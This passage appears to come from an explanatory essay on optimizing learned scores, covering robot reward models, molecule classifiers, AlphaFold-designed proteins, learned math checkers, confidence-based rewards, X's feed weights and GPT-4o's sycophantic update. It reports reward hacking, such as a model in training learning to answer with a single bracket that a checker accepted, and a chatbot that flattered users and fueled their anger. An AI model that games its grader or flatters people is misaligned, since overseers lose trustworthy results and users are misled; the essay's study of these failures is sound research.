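| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on actual completion. The success rate rose in both cases, so a developer who tracked only that rate would think Robometer was working.

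Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of the failures little happened, which made them easy to recognize. Given a success and a wrong-drawer failure, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Robometer's developers recommend ending an episode when its success probability exceeds 0.6. In one set of attempts, that threshold accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes.

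Failures that the reward model scores highly can become more common even if it scores real successes higher. Training of this kind usually penalizes the policy for moving far from where it started. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each outcome's initial probability by exp(score / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose successes start at 17% and score 0.8, wrong-drawer failures start at 14% and score 0.7, and other failures start at 69% and score 0.2. With β at 0.5, successes rise to 35% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, while other failures fall to 42%.

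Before training, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict that Robometer would make the robot stack the wrong block more often in only one of a task's three block arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. For the corrected images in the table, they redrew each attempt with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so opening the upper drawer no longer changed the image. This correction requires software that can redraw the scene, and it can't detect when a robot mishandles the right object.

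### Molecules that score well with only one classifier

Chemists face a similar problem when a program designs molecules to maximize a classifier's prediction that they will be active against a disease target. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether such a program finds active molecules or exploits quirks of the classifier. They split each data set in half, trained two classifiers on one half with different random seeds, and trained a third on the other half. One of the first two guided the search. Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that voted "active."

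All three classifiers were about equally accurate, so an active molecule should have scored well with all of them. During the search, the guiding classifier's scores kept rising, while the other two classifiers' scores leveled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting features specific to the guiding classifier and its training data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment and also scored molecules that the search had not produced, and found that the classifiers already disagreed about those. For one target, molecules with guiding scores between 0.5 and 0.6 scored below 0.2 on the classifier trained on the other half of the data. The data sets had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active. Langevin and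 colleagues estimated how much lower than the guiding scores this existing disagreement should make the control scores, and the search results fell within the expected range.

They then built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, for instance by using more trees and requiring more molecules in each branch. They also started the search from molecules like those in the training data. The gap between the scores nearly disappeared.

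This changes the explanation more than the practical advice. Even if the search adds no new error, picking the molecules that one unreliable classifier scores highest still selects those it overrates. The reply also shows that developers can detect the problem before searching by checking whether similar classifiers agree about the highest-scoring molecules.

Even when the classifiers agree, the molecules may not be good. In the repaired tasks, one search method still proposed strange structures, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing bonds between sulfur atoms. The classifiers had all learned from ordinary molecules, so nothing in their training led them to give these structures low scores. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (2025) also attributes this kind of failure to inputs far from the training data.

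### Proteins that existed only on the computer

Laboratory tests have shown that confidence can differ greatly from reality. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) designed proteins with AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and estimates the prediction's accuracy. They started with random sequences and changed them over hundreds of steps, looking for sequences that AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence would form a symmetrical shape.

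The researchers chose 150 designs with high confidence and put the genes encoding them into bacteria. Almost none gave a useful amount of soluble protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per liter of culture. A few were slightly soluble, but none of these passed both tests for the right form. RoseTTAFold, a second structure predictor, did not assign high confidence to most of the sequences.

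But the shapes turned out to be good. Wicky and colleagues kept them, discarded the sequences and generated new ones with ProteinMPNN, a network trained to propose sequences that fold into a given shape. Of 96 new designs, 71 gave high yields, with a median of 247 milligrams per liter. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) reports 73 soluble proteins from the same experiment. At least 21 designs also assembled from the right number of copies. The team determined the structures of seven designs from crystals, and all seven closely matched the predictions.

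AlphaFold2 still helped choose the new sequences, but it compared only 24 to 48 for each shape instead of steering hundreds of changes. Wicky and colleagues think this made the search much less likely to find sequences that merely exploit the predictor. ProteinMPNN was also trained on real proteins, so its proposals were more natural to begin with. Because the experiment changed both the amount of selection and the source of the sequences, it can't show how much each contributed.

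Later work found the same pattern. In *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site* (2024), the original sequence for a designed enzyme and two sequences from a first round of redesign produced no readily detectable protein. Six of eight sequences from later rounds did produce it. *AlphaDesign* (2025) still calls redesign a crucial ingredient when designing proteins with AlphaFold.

Part of the trouble is that AlphaFold2's confidence estimates how accurate a predicted shape is, not the chance that bacteria can make the protein in soluble form. In *Stabilizing Plasmodium falciparum proteins for small molecule drug discovery* (2026), confidence was high for every redesigned malaria protein and didn't separate those that worked well in the laboratory from those that didn't. Confidence can still rule out designs that are unlikely to fold, but once every candidate has a high score, raising the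 scores further may achieve nothing.

### Learned answer checkers

Developers who train language models on math problems need a program that compares each answer with the correct one. Hand-written rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they can reject a right one that is written differently, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours." Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rules rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. The researchers added a language model to recheck only the answers that the rules rejected.

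The model in training averaged 57.3% on six math benchmarks with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker, compared with 55.0% with rules alone. Huang and colleagues then trained the checker on labeled examples. On a fixed test set, the trained checker accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

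Training with the improved checker went worse. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, whose judgments closely matched people's, check a sample of answers from each stage. After about 450 rounds, the reward shot up. GPT-4o's scores moved away from the checker's and then fell steeply, and the model's accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long gibberish. Even the best version saved before the collapse averaged only 55.6%.

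In a separate test, the improved checker accepted empty symbols such as the bracket as correct 29.5% of the time. On a problem the model solves 5% of the time, answering with the bracket would earn about six times as much reward on average as a real attempt to solve it. The fixed test set contained ordinary answers from other models, so high accuracy on it was little evidence of how the checker would judge answers those models would never give.

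The original checker accepted such symbols almost as often, at 23.6%, but the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect the model wasn't capable enough to find the trick. If so, a training run without visible cheating shows only that this model didn't find a weakness, and a stronger one might.

Larger checkers were usually harder to fool, but not always. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of the empty symbols, while the math-specialized version of the same size accepted 18.9%. Two xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning first, were the most resistant. Both accepted 0.2%, though the smaller has only half a billion parameters. When Huang and colleagues used the larger xVerify model in training, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's and accuracy didn't collapse.

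They argue that written reasoning creates more chances for a misleading answer to affect the verdict. That is plausible, but the xVerify models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Unlike a checker, which compares an answer with a known solution, a model rewarded for confidence in its own answers has no such reference.

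## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own probabilities?

A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Developers can compute these probabilities without knowing the right answer, which makes them a convenient score to maximize. But they measure how likely the model is to write a text, and the most likely text can be bad.

### The likeliest text can be a strange one

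Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, so a program that always predicted the most likely sequence would never predict tails. But ten heads has a probability of only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Any particular sequence with six heads has a probability of only 0.12%, but there are 210 such sequences, so six heads come up 25% of the time.

Translation programs had this problem in the 2010s. The probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a 20-word translation in which each word has a probability of 70% has a probability of about 0.08%. An empty translation has only one step, stopping immediately. If the program gives that step a probability of 0.1%, the empty translation is more likely than the 20-word one.

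In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find a translation model's most probable output for every sentence in a standard English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, that output was the empty string. Beam search, which is normally used instead, had mostly hidden the problem because it usually failed to find the most probable output.

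In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) blamed bad translations more on the rule of choosing the most probable translation than on the model. Random samples from the model resembled real translations in several statistical respects. The most probable translation had so little of the total probability that Eikema and Aziz considered it essentially arbitrary.

Their remedy was to choose the translation with the highest expected utility, where utility measures a translation's similarity to those the model might produce. Suppose a model gives the empty string a probability of 10% and ten close paraphrases 9% each. If each paraphrase has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to the other paraphrases and 0 to the empty string, its expected utility is 0.09 + 0.81 × 0.8 ≈ 0.74. The empty string matches only itself, so its expected utility is 0.10.

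### Rewards for being sure

Reinforcement learning on a model's own probabilities changes those probabilities, which determine its later rewards, whereas choosing a translation with the same kind of score leaves the model unchanged. Several methods use these probabilities as rewards to train models on problems without known answers.

| Reward | What earns more |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Next-word predictions that are far from giving every word an equal chance |
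| Token entropy | Next-word predictions concentrated on a few words |
| Average log-probability | A response made of words the model considered likely |
| Probability | A response with a high product of word probabilities |
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one among several samples |

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) used self-certainty as the only reward. Their model did as well on math benchmarks as one trained with known answers, and better on programming, which it had not trained on. These results made the approach attractive, since human experts can't supply answers to every problem.

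### Why the initial favorite wins

Suppose a model answers a problem with 12 in 50% of its attempts, 15 in 40% and something else in the rest. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to responses that end in 12 and 0 to the others. With a penalty of weight β for changing the model, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward / β), so the odds of answering 12 grow by a factor of exp(1/β). If β is 1 and the vote is repeated after each round of training, the share of 12s rises from 50% to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three.

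This calculation doesn't use the right answer, so training makes the model more reliable if the answer is 12 but more certain of a mistake if it is 15. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the favorite answer's share approaches 100% as long as that answer stays the favorite and each update makes it more likely. This takes longer in practice because real updates move only part of the way toward each round's best policy.

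A reward equal to a response's total log-probability has a similar effect. With β at 1, each round squares every response's probability and rescales the results. The most likely response gains the most, but it may not contain the most common answer. Suppose ten solutions reach the right answer, each with a probability of 8%, and one wrong solution has a probability of 20%. The wrong solution's probability rises to 38% after one round and 80% after two.

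Sharpening can still raise accuracy considerably. Suppose a model gets the right answer 60% of the time on each of seven problems and 20% of the time on each of three others, where its most common answer is wrong. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 70%. A majority vote over many samples from the untrained model would also reach 70%, but the trained model needs only one sample per problem.

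The same training makes the model worse on the other three problems. Before training, at least one of ten attempts would be right 89% of the time. After complete sharpening, every attempt gives the same wrong answer, so there would be no correct attempts for later training with a reliable checker to reward.

### Early gains from better formatting

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained several Qwen models on 7,500 math problems, with self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability as rewards. Each update used 128 problems, with eight solutions per problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems.

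| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| The same model after instruction training | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

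Zhang and colleagues describe a general pattern of early gains followed by a decline, often to below the starting level, but their results varied by model and benchmark. With a reward based on token entropy, Qwen3-4B was still almost 20 points above its starting accuracy on MATH500 at step 80, but on the harder AIME 2025 problems it had risen from 50% to 61.5% and then fallen to 30.8%. The model already specialized in math kept improving on both benchmarks it could complete. The instruction-trained model, which had less uncertainty to remove, got worse on MATH500 from the start.

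The researchers also checked where the first model's early gain came from by counting correct answers regardless of format. There were 291 at the start, 289 at step 20 and 235 at step 40, while badly formatted responses fell from 67 to 3 and then 2. The model therefore scored higher at step 20 without solving more problems, because it put more of its answers where the grading program could read them.

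One problem was to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training on token entropy, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens, but then kept revisiting how to write it until it reached its token limit. After 40 training steps, it solved the problem concisely. After 80, it made an arithmetic error while adding the terms and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

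Zhang and colleagues connect this change to words such as "wait," "but" and "maybe," which tend to appear where the model is uncertain about what comes next. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on self-certainty, these words became about a third less common by step 80. Making them rarer can end a pointless loop of checking, but it can also remove checks that would have caught an error. The counts show that the two changes happened together, but they don't show that the missing words caused the errors.

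### A reward that rises while accuracy falls

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems with majority voting, which rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. At first, the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers. Later, its majority-vote reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell.

They tested five rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty for changing the model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

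The models failed in different ways depending on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, much as searching for the most probable translation can return an empty one. Rewarding low token entropy or high average log-probability led to repetition, because adding predictable text to a response improves its average. Models rewarded for self-certainty or for matching the majority answer degraded more slowly and did not collapse within the first pass through the data.

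In another experiment, the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model surer of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. Training can correct an answer because choosing the most likely word at each step doesn't always produce the response with the highest reward. On the two corrected problems, the sampled response with the highest reward was usually right.

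Training on a wrong answer didn't always hurt performance elsewhere. The researchers trained the model, one problem at a time, on six problems where the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. It learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Sharpening apparently spread to these problems, where the model's more confident responses happened to be right.

Small sets of problems gave the best results. With majority voting and 600 updates in every run, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 problems produced gains on two separate benchmarks even when the problems were chosen so that almost all of the initial majority answers were wrong. He et al. therefore recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small set of problems that it has to solve anyway. When they trained on the 40 problems of the AMC23 benchmark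 without using the answers, accuracy rose and stayed up on both those problems and the harder AIME24.

### Why more problems can make things worse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that a larger training set would be more dangerous because of the parameters that problems share. Sharpening each problem separately doesn't explain this danger.

Start with one problem that has two possible answers, A and B. The model answers A with probability p, and training takes a majority vote over three samples. When all three say A, the update raises the log-odds of A by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and when all three say B, it lowers them by an amount proportional to p. The effects of two-to-one votes cancel on average in the simplest version of the algorithm. The average push toward A is therefore

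p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is 0.048 at p = 0.6, −0.048 at p = 0.4, and zero at p = 0.5. On each problem, the model therefore moves toward whichever answer is currently more probable. The push fades as p nears 0 or 1, so the model stays with that answer.

In Ding's model, each problem has its own parameter, and a shared parameter makes A more or less likely on every problem. In a language model, the shared parameter might correspond to a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets a contribution from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows the sharpening on each problem but not the growth of a shared bias.

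If half the problems favor A and half favor B, their effects on the shared parameter cancel at first. Random sampling then creates a slight tilt toward one answer. The tilt grows as long as most problems are undecided (in this model, while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79). If the problems settle quickly, each keeps the answer it favored. If they settle slowly because there are many of them, the tilt can grow large enough to give every problem the same answer.

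Ding simulated this with initial majorities that were right on 80% of problems. In one setting, the threshold was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near 80% below the threshold but fell to 50% above it, while the model's agreement with itself rose to 99.9%. The threshold is close to the 512 problems in He's experiment only by coincidence, because it depends on how strongly the problems influence one another, and Ding chose that strength for the simulation.

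An experiment with a small neural network gave more direct evidence. The network had to determine whether the first three digits of a six-digit input had a larger sum than the last three. Trained by majority vote, it often ended up giving the same answer to every input. Ding then built a version in which swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the answer, which removed the shared tilt toward one answer. This version never collapsed, but the collapse returned when Ding added a shared tilt back.

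The theory was less successful at predicting individual results. Measurements of the untrained network correctly predicted, in 71% of the settings, whether most runs would collapse, which is no better than always predicting a collapse. A bonus for keeping the two answers equally common did not preserve accuracy, because the network used both answers but assigned them by a rule unrelated to the task. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the explanation for He's results remains a plausible hypothesis.

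A model's judgment can be more useful when judging is easier than the original task. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct, and that judgment was the reward. This reward worked much better than average log-probability. An instruction-trained model improved from just over 60% to over 80%, probably because checking an expression takes only arithmetic, while finding one takes a search.

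### The probability of a known answer

A model's probabilities are a much safer reward when they are for an answer someone else supplied. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the model write out its reasoning. They then append the reference answer and reward the reasoning with the probability the model gives that answer.

Suppose the usual reward is 1 for exactly matching the reference answer, y*, and 0 for anything else. After a given piece of reasoning, the expected reward is

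Σ P(y | question, reasoning) × 1[y = y*] = P(y* | question, reasoning)

where the sum covers every answer y that the model could write. All terms except one are zero. If the model has a 30% chance of writing the reference answer, sampling an answer gives a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. Using the probability gives 0.3 every time. The average is the same, but the chance variation from sampling the answer is gone. Zhou and colleagues prove that this never makes the training updates noisier.

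Rewarding a model for the probability it assigns to the reference answer can avoid the main fault of confidence rewards, which is that they reward certainty even when the answer is wrong. A model that becomes certain of a wrong answer assigns a lower probability to the reference answer, so its reward falls. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, training with this reward raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% when a separate language model checked the answers.

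The equation treats only one string as correct. If the reference is "8/5," then "1.6" gets no credit. Suppose one line of reasoning leads to "1.6" 80% of the time and "8/5" 10% of the time, while another leads to "8/5" half the time and to wrong answers otherwise. The first is right 90% of the time but gets a reward of 0.1, while the second is right 50% of the time and gets 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes this as replacing the false acceptances of learned checkers with the false rejections of exact matching. Adding equivalent answers to the references helped only slightly.

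### Averaging probabilities instead of multiplying them

The exact probability of a long answer is tiny even when the model's reasoning is good, because it is a product of many numbers below 1. It is also sensitive to the probability of a single unlikely token. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares two three-token answers, one with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 and the other with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is five times as large for the second answer, but the average is only slightly higher, at 0.55 compared with 0.537.

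They used the average as the reward, after subtracting the score that the same reference answer gets without any reasoning. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems. Replacing the average with the exact probability reduced this to 33.5%. They also asked people to judge sampled responses to 50 general questions. The average ranked a right response above a wrong one to the same question about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a trained checker and 61% for hand-written rules.

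But the average is no longer the probability of producing the reference answer. Suppose that answer has three tokens. After one line of reasoning, the model gives the first two tokens a probability of 1 and the third a probability of 0, for an average of 0.67. After another, it gives each token a probability of 0.6. The first line of reasoning has the higher average, although it never produces the reference answer and the second does so 22% of the time. This could happen with an answer such as "x = 12," where the model easily predicts "x" and "=" but gets the number wrong.

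Rewarding the logarithm of the probability changes the goal in a different way. Suppose one style of reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 or 0.01 with equal chances, while another always gives it 0.3. The first succeeds more often, averaging 45.5% against 30%, but its average log-probability is lower, at −2.4 compared with −1.2. Rewarding the logarithm therefore favors the second style, because the logarithm heavily penalizes probabilities near zero.

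Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards directly in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on short-answer math problems from the DeepScaleR collection.

| Reward | Random sampling | Likeliest words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| Exact probability | 36.8% | 38.7% |
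| Average token probability | 28.8% | 39.2% |
| Log-probability | 25.8% | 37.9% |

All four rewards gave similar results when the model picked its most likely words. When it sampled at random, it scored eight points lower with averaging than with the exact probability, and eleven points lower with log-probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a model trained on log-probability keeps some probability on every plausible answer, which helps it avoid confident errors. This makes its probabilities more informative but a random sample less likely to be right.

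These results seem to conflict with Yu's, where the exact probability did far worse than the average. Answer length probably explains much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues kept only reference answers shorter than seven tokens. When Yu's team reproduced that method, it scored 47.6% on TheoremQA instead of 33.5%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise describes log-probability as more practical for long answers.

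On long mathematical proofs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that training on the exact probability barely improved how well the model predicted the reference. Training on the average or the logarithm worked better, but the models improved by dropping most of their reasoning. Qwen's reasoning shrank from about 226 tokens to ten or fewer, and the results only matched those of ordinary training on the proofs without reasoning. Forcing the model to keep reasoning made its predictions worse.

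### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing "70%" after its answer. A reward that compares this number with whether the answer was right can make an honest number the best choice.

A simple reward can encourage a model to misstate its confidence. Suppose a model earns its stated confidence q when it is right and loses q when it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, its expected reward is pq − (1 − p)q = q(2p − 1). At p = 0.7, saying 70% earns 0.28 on average and saying 100% earns 0.4. The model therefore does best by claiming certainty whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

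The Brier score uses the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is −(q − c)², and its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is largest when q equals p. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it outputs a confidence of 70%, 0.25 if it outputs 50% and 0.30 if it outputs 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

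The Brier score was designed for forecasters, who can't choose what they forecast. A language model also chooses its answer, which creates a loophole. It can give an answer that it knows is wrong, state a confidence of 0% and lose nothing. Adding the reward for a right answer closes the loophole:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If a model reports its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that chance honestly.

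The two parts of the reward also need the right balance. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On problems that hard, the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithm of the probability assigned to the result causes the same problem. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt then earns 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average.

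*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on the sum of correctness and the Brier score. The models became much better calibrated and stayed about as accurate as models trained on correctness alone. Training on correctness alone made calibration worse, as one would expect from a reward that scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer.

A scoring rule trains the model to report how likely the grader is to accept its answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be correct. A model could still exploit the trained math checker that accepted empty symbols, such as an opening bracket, 29.5% of the time. Answering with the bracket and stating a confidence of 29.5% would give an average reward of 0.295², or 0.087. A real attempt at a problem the model solves 5% of the time, with a stated confidence of 5%, would average 0.0025. Adding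 the Brier score raises the bracket's advantage from about six times to about 35 times, because the average combined reward is the square of the chance of success.

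## What happens when the predicted chance of a click or a bad outcome is treated as the benefit of acting?

Many organizations decide what to do by treating a predicted probability as if it were the benefit of acting. A social network shows people the posts they are most likely to react to, and a phone company sends gifts to the customers most likely to leave. Each probability is used in a single decision, so the problems with adding scores over long episodes don't arise.

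Sometimes the two are the same. Suppose all that matters is whether some event happens, so the event has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0. The expected utility of an action is then

P(event if we take the action) × 1 + P(no event if we take the action) × 0 = P(event if we take the action)

A program that plays Go can safely maximize its probability of winning, because a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50. Late in a game, it may rightly give up points to make a win slightly more likely.

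The predicted probability of an event can be treated as the benefit of acting only under two conditions. First, the event has to be all that matters. A Go program that maximizes its chance of winning would need a different score if the prize money depended on the margin. Second, the prediction has to be of how likely the event is if we take the action. People in hospital are more likely to die this month than people at home, but someone having a heart attack should still go to hospital.

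Calibration guarantees neither condition. A forecast of whether someone will reply to a post can be exactly right whether or not the reply is a good thing.

### How X scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed. The system collects recent posts from accounts the viewer follows and from strangers, and a neural network predicts how likely the viewer is to like each one, reply to it, report it and so on. In the code's documentation, X (2026) gives the score as

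score = sum over actions of [ weight × P(action) ]

The feed shows the posts with the highest scores after adjustments such as a discount for posts from strangers. Twitter released an earlier formula of this kind in 2023, the first major platform to do so according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*.

X published its working weights on August 13, 2026, and Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). X has since changed some of them. The newer numbers below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who read the code with the help of an AI model.

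| Predicted action | August 2026 | After November 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

X's August weights multiply the chance that one particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. When the weights came out, many people divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct this mistake. They also explained that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

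The rarity of reports would be a strange reason to raise their weight. An expected utility already accounts for rarity, because it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. The weight on a report should depend only on how bad it is for the viewer to see a post worth reporting. If X raised the weight to make up for rarity, the score may still be useful for sorting posts, but it isn't the expected benefit of showing them.

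### Angry replies

In August, a predicted reply had a weight of 5, ten times that of a like. The formula has one term for all replies, so "congratulations!" and "you should be ashamed" get the same weight.

Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same viewer has a 3% chance of liking an infuriating political post, an 8% chance of replying and a 0.2% chance of tapping "not interested." With the newer weights from the table and a weight of 5 for a reply, the photo scores 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19. The political post scores 0.02 + 0.40 − 0.11 = 0.31, so it ranks above the photo even if all of these probabilities are exactly right.

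There is some evidence that this happens on X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses feeds collected in September and October 2024 from 715 American users who had also filled in a questionnaire about their values. Posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect their values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but it was through replies that people engaged with content that clashed with their values. The study was observational, so it can't show how much of the mismatch the reply term caused.

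Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, was more definite in response to the study. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that X had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving the predictor a "15x boost" on friends' posts. The published code seems to apply a smaller boost. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another AI-assisted reading, finds that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it four times as large, when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original. In the example, this raises the holiday photo's score to 0.34, just enough to put it ahead of the political post.

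The boost relies on people being less likely to argue with their friends, which is probably true on average, but it doesn't measure whether a reply is friendly. In a newer change, X labels posts that try to attract replies and, according to its description of the label, doesn't count predicted replies toward their ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that the last switch for this change is on.

### Do people want what they engage with?

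The best evidence on this question comes from an earlier version of the same feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 Twitter users in the United States, recruited in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

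The table shows how the ranked tweets compared with the newest ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers varied).

| Answer | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
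| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's engagement ranking produced a feed that people liked barely more than one sorted by time, and they wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in the time-sorted feed. The ranking did increase engagement, since Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it was used.

A defender of engagement ranking could reply that behavior is better evidence of what people want than a survey is. People may tell a researcher that they dislike political fights and still enjoy them. The survey can't rule this out, though it would be odd for people to enjoy something they would rather not see again.

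Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. If healthy public debate matters as well as the reader's satisfaction, a perfect prediction of what readers say they want isn't a utility either. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. Both results come from a small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had already selected, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might get different results.

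A later experiment compared three feeds on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election (Northwestern University, 2026). One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the influence of extremely frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that the engagement feed amplified toxic content and made people see politics as more polarized. The third feed reduced divisive content, and people enjoyed the platform more.

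### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

Chatbot companies can also collect reactions. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

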